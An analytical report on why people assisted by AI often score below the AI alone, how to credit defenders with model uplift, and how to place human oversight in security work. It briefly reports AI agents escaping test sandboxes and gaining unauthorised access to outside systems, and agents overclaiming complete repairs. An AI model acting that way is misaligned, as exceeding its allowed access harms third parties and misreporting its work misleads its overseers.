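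Assisted people may fall short partly because they learn too slowly how good a system is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people decide whether to accept a simulated AI's answers about grammar, travel plans and images. As participants saw how often the AI was right, they adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as probability theory prescribes. Their decisions to accept its answers depended mainly on those estimates. They also carried their expectations from one task to the next, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. People who formed their opinion of AI on an older model may likewise take a long time to trust a better one.

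Some people override an AI's right answers even though they don't particularly dislike algorithms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that this behaviour, which it calls under-reliance, may also come from people's confidence in their own ability. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet giving them its assessments did not improve their performance on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar attributes this to the radiologists giving the AI's output too little weight, which he calls automation neglect.

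But people also accept too many wrong answers, which lowers c. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six written cases. Physicians whose AI gave only accurate suggestions scored 84.9%, while those who had errors planted in three of the six suggestions scored 73.3%. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians were 11.3 points less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked alone.

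Telling people to trust AI more would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows the same problem on 122 questions where a model had little confidence in its answer. Seeing the model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had got right. On the 76 it had got wrong, where people's help was most valuable, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

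### Whether explanations help

A good explanation could in principle reduce both kinds of error by making right answers more convincing and wrong ones easier to spot. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

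| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI (points) | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first item | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.

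Radiologists followed about 30% of the model's wrong answers whether it gave step-by-step reasoning or a bare diagnosis. The main advantage of the reasoning over the bare diagnosis was that radiologists accepted more of the right answers. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors, but it clearly did so only in comparison with the list.

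GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning received better advice. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for this, but the advantage disappeared among cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On those cases, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare diagnosis. The researchers note that this check leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference. It is therefore unclear how much of the 12-point gain came from the explanations and how much from better answers.

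Even with step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists scored below GPT-4 alone. The break-even formula roughly explains why. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases, and the radiologists overrode at most about 9% of its right answers, so to score below 80% they must have corrected fewer than 37% of its errors. But they rejected about 70% of its wrong answers, which means that nearly half of those rejections, or more, led to another wrong diagnosis. When there are many possible answers, people can recognise that the AI is wrong and still not find the right one.

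*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, unless they help the person check the AI's answer. A radiologist can compare a reasoning step with the scan, but may find nothing to check in a confident paragraph. Where checking is impossible, people can instead find out how often the AI is right on different kinds of case, and defer to it on those where it usually does better than they do.

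People who never learn whether the AI was right have little chance of learning when to override it. Berger and colleagues found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis gave participants feedback on the correct answers. When people got explanations without feedback, teams did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11). When people got both, the estimate was positive but uncertain (0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so some other difference between them may explain these results.

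### Matching four causes to the cases

People assisted by a model can do worse than the model alone because they get poor answers from it, override its right answers, or have weaker tools than the AI agent. The gap can also appear because the test overstates how well the AI performs on its own.

| Study | Poor elicitation | Override of right answers | Weaker tools | Flattering AI-alone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
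| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Guessed | Not measured | No | Likely |
| McDuff and colleagues | Unlikely | Reported in interviews | No | Possible, partly checked |
| Everett and colleagues | Unlikely | Not measured separately | No | Unlikely |
| Tang and colleagues | Suggested by chat logs | Probably minor | Yes, effect unknown | Yes |
| Basque and colleagues; Doria and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, and older models | Possible |
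| Aguirre and colleagues; Sperisen and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, and older models | Possible |
| Zhang and colleagues | Guessed | Suggested by correlation | No | Yes, partly measured |
| Bono | No | Measured | No | No |
| Spitzer and colleagues | No | Measured | No | Possible |

The physician trials give only weak support to a common explanation among researchers, that assisted people fall short because they prompt the AI poorly. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians who pasted in the whole case did not score higher than those who didn't, and Google's clinicians fell short even with the case and first question supplied. This explanation is more convincing for the hacking contest, where the chat logs contain many poor requests, but nobody tested whether better prompts would have raised the players' scores.

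The strongest evidence is that people override right answers. In the phishing and radiology trials, people saw fixed answers from the AI, so the researchers could count how often they rejected right ones. People rejected 12% of the right answers about attacks in the phishing trial, and between 6% and 25% of the right answers in the radiology trial, depending on the kind of explanation. The 16-point gap in the GPT-4 diagnostic trial is the best-known example of a shortfall but one of the least well explained. The trial doesn't report how often physicians saw a right answer and rejected it.

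Players overriding the AI is unlikely to explain much of the gap in the hacking contest, because a correct flag earns points immediately and nobody has a reason to reject it. The players' weaker tools are a more likely cause, because the agents could run commands themselves, but nobody has measured how much the tools held the players back. In the RAND exercises and the reverse-engineering studies, the agents also used newer models than the people did, which accounts for part of the gap.

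Tests can also overstate how well the AI performs alone, for example if researchers report only the best of several models or use cases from its training data. The biology study and Google's trial allow rough checks on these two effects. But nobody has measured how much of the gap in the GPT-4 trial came from the refined prompt given to the model and from scoring that rewarded thorough writing.

### The argument that physicians will drag AI down

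In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. According to Medical Economics, the essay argues that language models already outperform physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. When an AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person to correct its errors tends to make the results worse. The essay attributes this to algorithm aversion and to the skill people lose by relying on AI. It predicts that AI will be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

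The essay relies on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and the review of 52 clinical studies. It also relies on the GPT-4 diagnostic trial, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). This evidence supports the essay's claim about the recent past better than its forecast. The essay dismisses a less favourable meta-analysis of 83 studies because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT, but the GPT-4 trial and most of the systems in Vaccaro's meta-analysis are old too.

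One of the essay's comparisons also makes physicians look worse than necessary. It contrasts the 60% of complex cases in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first with 15.9% for 20 internists. That 15.9% matches the clinicians' score in Google's trial before they could look anything up. With ordinary search they reached 24.3%, which still leaves o3 far ahead. Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

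The forecast depends on how physicians respond as models improve. A physician who never overrode the AI would score the same as the AI, so better models don't automatically create a shortfall. But as the AI becomes more accurate, the rate of wrong overrides that physicians can tolerate falls quickly, and the experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests that people are slow to adjust their trust to the evidence. Physicians could therefore keep scoring below the AI alone for as long as models improve faster than their users notice.

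The main objection to the essay is that its evidence comes mostly from tidy written cases. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI will often outperform physicians when given curated facts, and that physicians may sometimes hinder it. But patients usually don't know which facts matter, so a physician has to draw them out. Wachter cites an Oxford study in which a model diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople prompted it than when it received the written case.

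Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply, in the same piece, that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing someone else's symptoms. One described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", a mistake the patient would have been less likely to make. This is a fair defence of an AI that interviews patients directly, and it also makes the study good evidence that people can lower a model's score by prompting it poorly.

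Zeltzer and colleagues studied 461 real patient visits in which an AI questioned patients through an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and could read the AI's recommendations, but their own recommendations were worse than the AI's. This weakens the objection about curated facts, because the AI had gathered the information itself. The study doesn't show that the physicians rejected good advice, since they may not have read it.

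Some context never reaches the AI or the person grading its answer. A physician may reject the standard treatment because a patient can't afford it or won't come back for monitoring, and a grader working from the written record could count that as an error. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an article in which Parsons and Rodman argue that physicians must weigh such circumstances and remain accountable for treatment decisions even when AI is better at diagnosis. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, likewise told Axios that physicians have to stay in the loop (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Accountability is a reason to keep a physician responsible even if accuracy falls somewhat, but it isn't evidence against the claim that accuracy falls.

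Better workflows may reduce this shortfall. In the redesigned trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians working with GPT-4 scored close to GPT-4 alone, which suggests that a large shortfall isn't inevitable. But they did not outscore the model, so the trial doesn't show that supervision improved its answers.

The strongest evidence that human judgement can still add accuracy comes from combining diagnoses that people and models made independently. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of errors that tended to cancel out. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically. With this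 method, no single person has to decide whether to override the AI. The radiologists and the phishing analysts lost many of the AI's right answers when they made that decision.

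## How much of a model's ability to credit to defenders

An assessor estimating how much a new model will help defenders has to choose which score to credit them with. At the invented company with 100 planted flaws, the benefit to analysts is 50 flaws by the standalone score (90 instead of 40) but 20 by the assisted score (60 instead of 40). The assessor could also pick a figure in between, but would need a reason for it.

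### Borrowing a realised share from medicine

One way to get an intermediate figure is to apply the realised share from an existing trial to the new model. The physician trials are an obvious source because they compare people and AI on the same cases.

| Trial and workflow | Calculation | Realised share |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, medians | (76 − 74) / (92 − 74) | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 first, using the abstract's 90% | (85 − 75) / (90 − 75) | 67% |
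| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 second, using the abstract's 90% | (82 − 75) / (90 − 75) | 47% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 first, using the mean of 87% | (85 − 75) / (87 − 75) | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 second, using the mean of 87% | (82 − 75) / (87 − 75) | 58% |

The correct shares for the trial by Everett and colleagues are based on GPT-4's mean. Using the abstract's 90% instead lowers them by about 12 to 17 points.

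The 11% is even less certain. Goh and colleagues put the uplift between −4 and 8 points. Dividing those limits by GPT-4's 16-point lead over the control group gives a share between −25% and 50%, without accounting for uncertainty in the lead itself. The same calculation for the GPT-4-second workflow gives 33% to 80%, so the two ranges overlap.

At the invented company, an assessor who used a share of 11% would credit the analysts with about 46 flaws, and one who used 83% would credit them with about 82. An assessor could therefore reach very different conclusions just by choosing a different trial.

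Even precise shares from medicine would be a poor guide to security. The estimated share differed greatly between two procedures on the same vignettes, and security work differs from both. An analyst can often run an exploit to check whether a flaw is real, which makes it easier to accept the AI's right answers. But a defender also has to repair the flaw and install the fix, while the physicians only had to write an answer. Bono's phishing trial gives shares of 85% and 89% for a real security task, but sorting emails is a narrow part of a defender's work.

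The share also falls when a model improves but its users' results stay the same. If a newer system found 98 of the 100 flaws and the analysts using it still found 60, their share would drop from 40% to 34%, although they would be no worse off.

### How each score can mislead

The standalone score overstates what a team will achieve if the team must steer the AI and approve everything it does. Suppose the company's analysts have to check every finding, each check takes an hour, and they have 60 hours in total before the software ships. They will confirm at most 60 of the 90 flaws the system found. A newer system that finds 98 would have a higher standalone score, but the analysts could still confirm only 60.

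Over six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic describes human capacity to check findings as its bottleneck.

By contrast, the assisted score understates what a team will achieve if it lets an agent run by itself, especially if the trial gave people only a chatbot. RAND's volunteers failed most of the harder hacking exercises with the chatbots of 2025, but an agent built on newer models later solved them all. Assisted scores also go out of date quickly because trials with people are slow. Anthropic reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. A trial from early 2025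 might still describe how analysts use a chat window, but the help they get from the chatbot has changed.

A team may let an agent work alone on some tasks and supervise it on others. If u is the share of the work that the agent does unattended, a rough estimate of the team's score is

credit = u × A + (1 − u) × T

If the invented company lets the system handle a quarter of its code unattended (u = 0.25), the credit is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 60, or 67.5 flaws. This assumes flaws are equally hard to find in both parts of the code. It also ignores the time analysts save on the unattended part and can spend on the rest. Still, u is a better basis for the estimate than a share taken from medicine, because the company can say which work it is willing to leave to an agent.

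Assessors can also ask experts to estimate a model's effect on people from its standalone score. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) did this for attackers. The researchers built risk models for nine kinds of attack, each estimating the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. For one of these, nine security experts estimated how the figures would change as AI got better at two hacking benchmarks. The researchers also used language models in place of experts to produce more estimates.

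In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time increased the expected harm. But the experts' estimates of uplift varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The experts had to judge how much of the AI's benchmark performance attackers could use. Anyone estimating the same thing for defenders would face the same difficulty, since few security studies measure all three scores.

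### Whether attackers can use more of a model

A model may help attackers more than defenders because attackers can more easily let an agent run unattended. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, each success is worth v, and each failure costs c. Running it without supervision pays when p × v is greater than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as

p > c / (v + c)

In an invented example, an attacker gains $10,000 from a successful break-in and loses only $20 in model fees from a failed one, so the agent is worth running if it succeeds more than 0.2% of the time. A defender gains $10,000 from each good fix but loses $90,000 when a bad one takes down a live server, so the defender needs an agent that succeeds more than 90% of the time. The two could therefore reasonably make different decisions about supervising the same agent.

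Agents can also do damage outside the systems they are supposed to work on. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

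These incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, so they don't show how often an agent doing defensive work would behave this way. But a company whose agent broke into somebody else's network would have to answer to the owner and perhaps to a court, a risk that a criminal has already accepted.

The asymmetry is weaker for some attackers and defenders. A spy who wants to stay hidden in a network for months can't risk using an agent whose mistakes set off an alarm. Defenders can try each fix on a copy of the system first, so a failed fix does less harm and they can accept a lower success rate.

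Defenders also have advantages over attackers. They can give an agent the source code, whereas an attacker may have only the machine code. They can let it inspect live systems and logs without breaking in, and they have the legal authority to change what it finds. Some can also get models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic, for example, adjusts its safeguards for security professionals whose work it has verified.

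Some companies that own their code have been quick to patch it. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models so they can look for flaws in important software. In an early update, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

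These reports suggest that a defender with full access can use much of a model's ability. But they are company announcements without a control group, and a count of patches doesn't measure how serious the flaws were. The advantage also belongs mainly to whoever owns the software. A hospital that runs a commercial program usually has no source code to give an agent and must wait for the vendor to fix any flaws.

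### Attack and repair on nonpublic flaws

Source code and authority help defenders only if agents can write good repairs. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on flaws whose descriptions and fixes were not public, so that agents couldn't look up the answers. No people worked with the agents, so the results are standalone scores for attack and repair and don't measure uplift.

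The study used five software environments, each consisting of a program and a set of tests. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The researchers built the fifth environment themselves. Seven combinations of model and scaffold tried to exploit each flaw and, separately, to repair it, with three hours for each task. A repair had to remove the flaw and keep the program working. Fixed tests, rather than another language model, scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

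| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. Which score was higher also depended on the agent. Claude Code with Opus 5 averaged 0.600 for attack and 0.217 for repair, while OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.133 for attack and 0.233 for repair. An assessor who credited defenders with Claude Code's attack score would overstate its repair score almost threefold.

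The two scores aren't on exactly the same scale, because exploits and repairs must meet different criteria. Heldt and colleagues also chose software they knew well, so the five environments don't represent software in general. In a separate set of cryptographic tasks, repair scores were higher in both environments, by 0.596 and 0.204.

The researchers also compared attack and repair on 209 memory flaws that were already public. Here, each attempt simply succeeded or failed.

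| Agent | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the only model that repaired more flaws than it exploited, though the difference could be due to chance. It repaired three fewer than GPT-5.5 and exploited 40 fewer. A defender choosing between them would have little reason to prefer GPT-5.3-Codex, but a government worried about misuse might prefer it. The gap between a model's attack and repair scores therefore can't replace the scores themselves.

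Another experiment tested whether repairs would hold up against an attacker who could read them. Agents took turns attacking and defending the five nonpublic environments. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the source code before the attacker responded.

The attacker wins include rounds in which the defender's code failed to build or broke the program, so this result doesn't mean that attackers got around nearly every good repair. Twenty-five of the wins came from environments C and D0, where no agent had earned any credit for a repair in the main test either. The rounds also built on one another, and the researchers examined only five in detail. The experiment shows that these agents rarely produced a complete repair, but it does not show how often an attacker could defeat one.

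The researchers identified 524 testing periods in which a defender had stopped the original exploit. Another exploit still worked in 92 of them, or 18%, which is a more informative measure of partial repairs. Some of these repairs were unfinished, so the rate for final versions could be lower.

Agents were also unreliable judges of their own repairs. In a sample of records from the nonpublic environments, agents claimed a complete repair 12 times, and 9 of those repairs received less than full credit. Twelve claims is a small number, but defenders should still independently test any repair that an agent says is complete.

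Telling the agents where in the source code to look raised repair scores by 0.11 to 0.19 in three environments but made no difference in C and D0. A defender's knowledge of the code is therefore an advantage, but it didn't make up for an agent's inability to repair a difficult flaw.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

In Anthropic's disclosure programme, models find flaws faster than people can deal with them. The company keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software and that it has reported or plans to report to each project's maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an article in Infosecurity Magazine, covers a review of this ledger by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

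| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's total findings rose by 11,813 between early September and early November, and the number marked fixed rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

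The ledger's "fixed" label misses some repairs. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives a higher count of 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, but that is still only about 12% of the 5,087 reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, points out that the dashboard's count includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report.

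Many reports were also recent. Nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries had appeared since 8 September, and Anthropic notes that patches take a long time to create. In May, when only 75 serious flaws had been patched, the company similarly explained that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers normally had before Anthropic published a flaw, according to SecurityWeek. That no longer explained the oldest cases by November, when Anthropic acknowledged that it had reported some serious flaws more than 90 days earlier and still not published them.

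According to the dashboard, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Some confirmed flaws were still unreported because nobody had had time to report them. Maintainers had patched 629 flaws, and those patches don't protect users until they install them. An assessor who credited defenders with every candidate would count about 60 times as many flaws as had been patched, and some of the candidates would turn out to be false alarms or duplicates.

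False alarms use up maintainers' time too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 whose results VulnCheck describes, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still needed assessment. The much higher 94.2% rate is not directly comparable, because it covers only findings that outside firms had checked and includes real bugs that a maintainer may decide not to fix, for example because an attacker is unlikely to reach them.

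The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic reports to other people's open-source projects. It leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, so it doesn't show that defenders in general fix only a few per cent of what AI finds. KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning service that checks every finding and includes proof with each report. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Fewer, better-checked reports may be easier to act on, though KIberblick has an interest in promoting its method.

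Control over the software probably matters as well. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, where it didn't have to wait for an outside maintainer (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). The two totals aren't directly comparable, because an internal "issue" may be much smaller than a software vulnerability. EconoTimes also doesn't say how many of these issues AI found or fixed.

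Attackers, like defenders, have to do more than find flaws. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This makes the slow pace of repair less alarming for the moment, but it is little evidence about flaws that attackers find and keep secret.

From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90, leaving less time for fixes. It made the change because models are increasingly rediscovering one another's findings, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company accepts that some flaws can't be fixed that quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many products follow. The number of flaws fixed before an attacker is likely to find them is therefore a more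 useful measure for defenders than the number found.

### What an assessment should report

Developers' safety policies often set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many of these thresholds don't specify whether the people used for comparison have AI themselves. An assessment of defensive uplift would avoid this ambiguity by reporting all three scores on the same tasks. For the invented company, the assessment might look like this.

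| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Find 100 planted flaws in one program |
| Unassisted score | 40 |
| Assisted score | 60 |
| Standalone score | 90 |
| Model | One named version for both people and agent, with the test dates |
| Tools | The same source code, scanner and test server for both |
| Autonomy allowed | The agent may scan and run tests alone, but a person checks each finding |

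The task should match the benefit the assessor wants to credit. This example supports a claim about finding flaws. A claim about protection would need separate scores for working repairs, including whether they stop further attacks and how long they take to reach users.

If the people and the standalone run can't have the same model and tools, the assessment should describe the differences instead of treating the whole gap as a shortfall. Version names and dates let readers see when a newer model has overtaken the one tested. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, so a result for a chatbot shouldn't become a general estimate of what AI does for analysts.

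The entry for autonomy should describe what the defender will allow the agent to do, which may be much less than the developer allowed in its demonstration. It should state which actions the agent can take alone, which ones need approval, and how many approvals the staff can handle in a day. If the invented company later lets the agent install minor fixes by itself, the score of 60 will no longer reflect how its team works, and it will need a new test.

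## Where to place human judgement in AI-assisted defence

An analyst on a security team that uses AI can direct the system at every step, check its work before it takes effect, or review a sample afterwards. The choice affects how much the team loses to poor prompts, slow manual tools and mistaken overrides.

### Five arrangements

The entry for steering compares it with the AI working alone, and the other entries compare each arrangement with steering.

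| Arrangement | Source of shortfall it removes | Source of shortfall it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: a person directs the AI throughout | Missing context, if the person supplies it | Poor prompts, manual tools and mistaken overrides |
| Approval: the AI does the work, but a person approves each action | Poor prompts and manual tools | A queue of actions waiting for approval |
| Escalation: the AI acts, but passes uncertain cases to a person | Poor prompts, manual tools, and overrides where the AI is confident | Confident errors that nobody sees |
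| Independent judgement: a person and the AI judge separately, and a reviewer settles disagreements | Poor prompts, and the influence of each judgement on the other | Double work, and errors that both make |
| Audit: the AI acts, and a person checks samples afterwards | Poor prompts, manual tools and overrides | Errors that do damage before anyone finds them |

Escalation and audit reduce mistaken overrides by letting most of the AI's answers stand. Requiring human approval doesn't remove these overrides, because a person still decides every case.

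### What analysts ask when they steer

One group of professional analysts used GPT-4 by steering it. In *LLMs in the SOC* (security operations centre), Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that watches other organisations' systems for attacks. The analysts sent 3,090 queries over ten months, starting in May 2023. About 31% of the queries concerned commands, and a typical one asked what a command did. Another 22% asked GPT-4 to write or edit text, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

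Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer to make decisions themselves, and recommend that tools offer evidence instead of verdicts. But the analysts also had little reason to ask GPT-4 for verdicts. It had no access to the company's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it may often have lacked the information needed to reach a verdict.

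Use also varied widely. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 were in a low-use group. The researchers didn't measure accuracy or speed, so the study can't show whether asking for more verdicts would have improved the analysts' decisions. If GPT-4 could have judged some alerts better than the analysts did, they lost most of that benefit because they rarely asked for its verdict.

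Interviews with 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) suggest that this caution isn't limited to one company. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks. Their usual problem is false alarms, but as they delegate more to AI, they worry more about missing attacks by relying on it too much.

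### An alert-triage example

Suppose a security operations centre receives 1,000 alerts a day, and an AI labels each one as an attack or harmless. All the numbers in this example are invented. The AI labels 900 alerts correctly. When analysts review its labels, they correct 40% of the wrong ones but also change 5% of the right ones.

If the analysts review every label, they correct 40 errors but make 45 correct labels wrong. That leaves 895 correct labels, five fewer than the AI produced alone.

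Now suppose the AI passes only its 200 least confident labels to the analysts. If it tends to be less confident when it is wrong, those 200 might include 60 of the 100 errors. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, they will include only about 20.

| Arrangement | Errors the analysts see | Errors corrected | Right labels spoiled | Correct labels at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
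| Approval of all 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| Escalation of 200, confidence tracks errors | 60 | 24 | 7 | 917 |
| Escalation of 200, confidence unrelated to errors | 20 | 8 | 9 | 899 |

The analysts are equally skilled in every row. When they approve every label, they break even only if they correct wrong labels at nine times the rate at which they spoil right ones, and their actual ratio is eight. When the AI's confidence tracks its errors, only 70% of the escalated labels are right, so the break-even ratio falls to 2.3, which the same analysts easily exceed.

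Escalation also gives the analysts more time per alert. If they would have one minute per alert when reviewing all 1,000, they have five when reviewing only 200. If the extra time lets them correct 60% of the errors they see, the number of correct labels rises to 929 when the AI tends to be less confident in its wrong labels, but only to 903 when its confidence is unrelated to its errors.

The table counts every error equally, which favours escalation. Even when the AI's confidence tracks its errors, 40 errors remain among the 800 alerts that nobody reads. Analysts approving every label would have corrected 16 of those errors, but also made 38 correct labels wrong. If the 16 errors were all missed attacks and the 38 new errors only caused false alarms, approval would be better than escalation once a missed attack did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. The scoring in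 Bono's phishing trial weighted missed attacks four times as heavily as false alarms. A team could therefore escalate uncertain alerts and also review every alert about its most important systems, however confident the AI is.

### Evidence for dividing cases by confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that dividing cases in this way can work. In *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight*, they had people and an AI fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times. The researchers took its most common rating as its answer, and the share of ratings that matched it as its confidence.

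| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 sentences where the AI was least certain, it was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. These sentences were 15% of the total but, on the published figures, contained about 47% of the AI's errors. The AI's confidence therefore tracked its errors fairly well, and people did better than the AI where it was uncertain, both of which are necessary for escalation to work.

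The researchers chose the cut-off for "uncertain" using the same sentences, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is, although a range of other cut-offs also worked. The majority votes combined an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and few security teams could have five analysts read the same alert. But individual raters in a later round averaged 69.3% on the uncertain sentences, so the advantage didn't depend entirely on voting.

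Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or confidence, they did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from sources worked better. It raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not measurably lower it where the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). This fits Singh and colleagues' recommendation to give analysts evidence instead of verdicts.

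As the pool of raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the people who saw the evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. A security team would therefore need to keep retesting any help it gives its analysts.

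Two later studies by overlapping teams found much smaller gains or none. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5 mini alone answered 68.9% of 952 test questions correctly, and dividing the questions between people and the model by confidence raised this only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence was also similar on right and wrong answers, as in the last row of the alert example.

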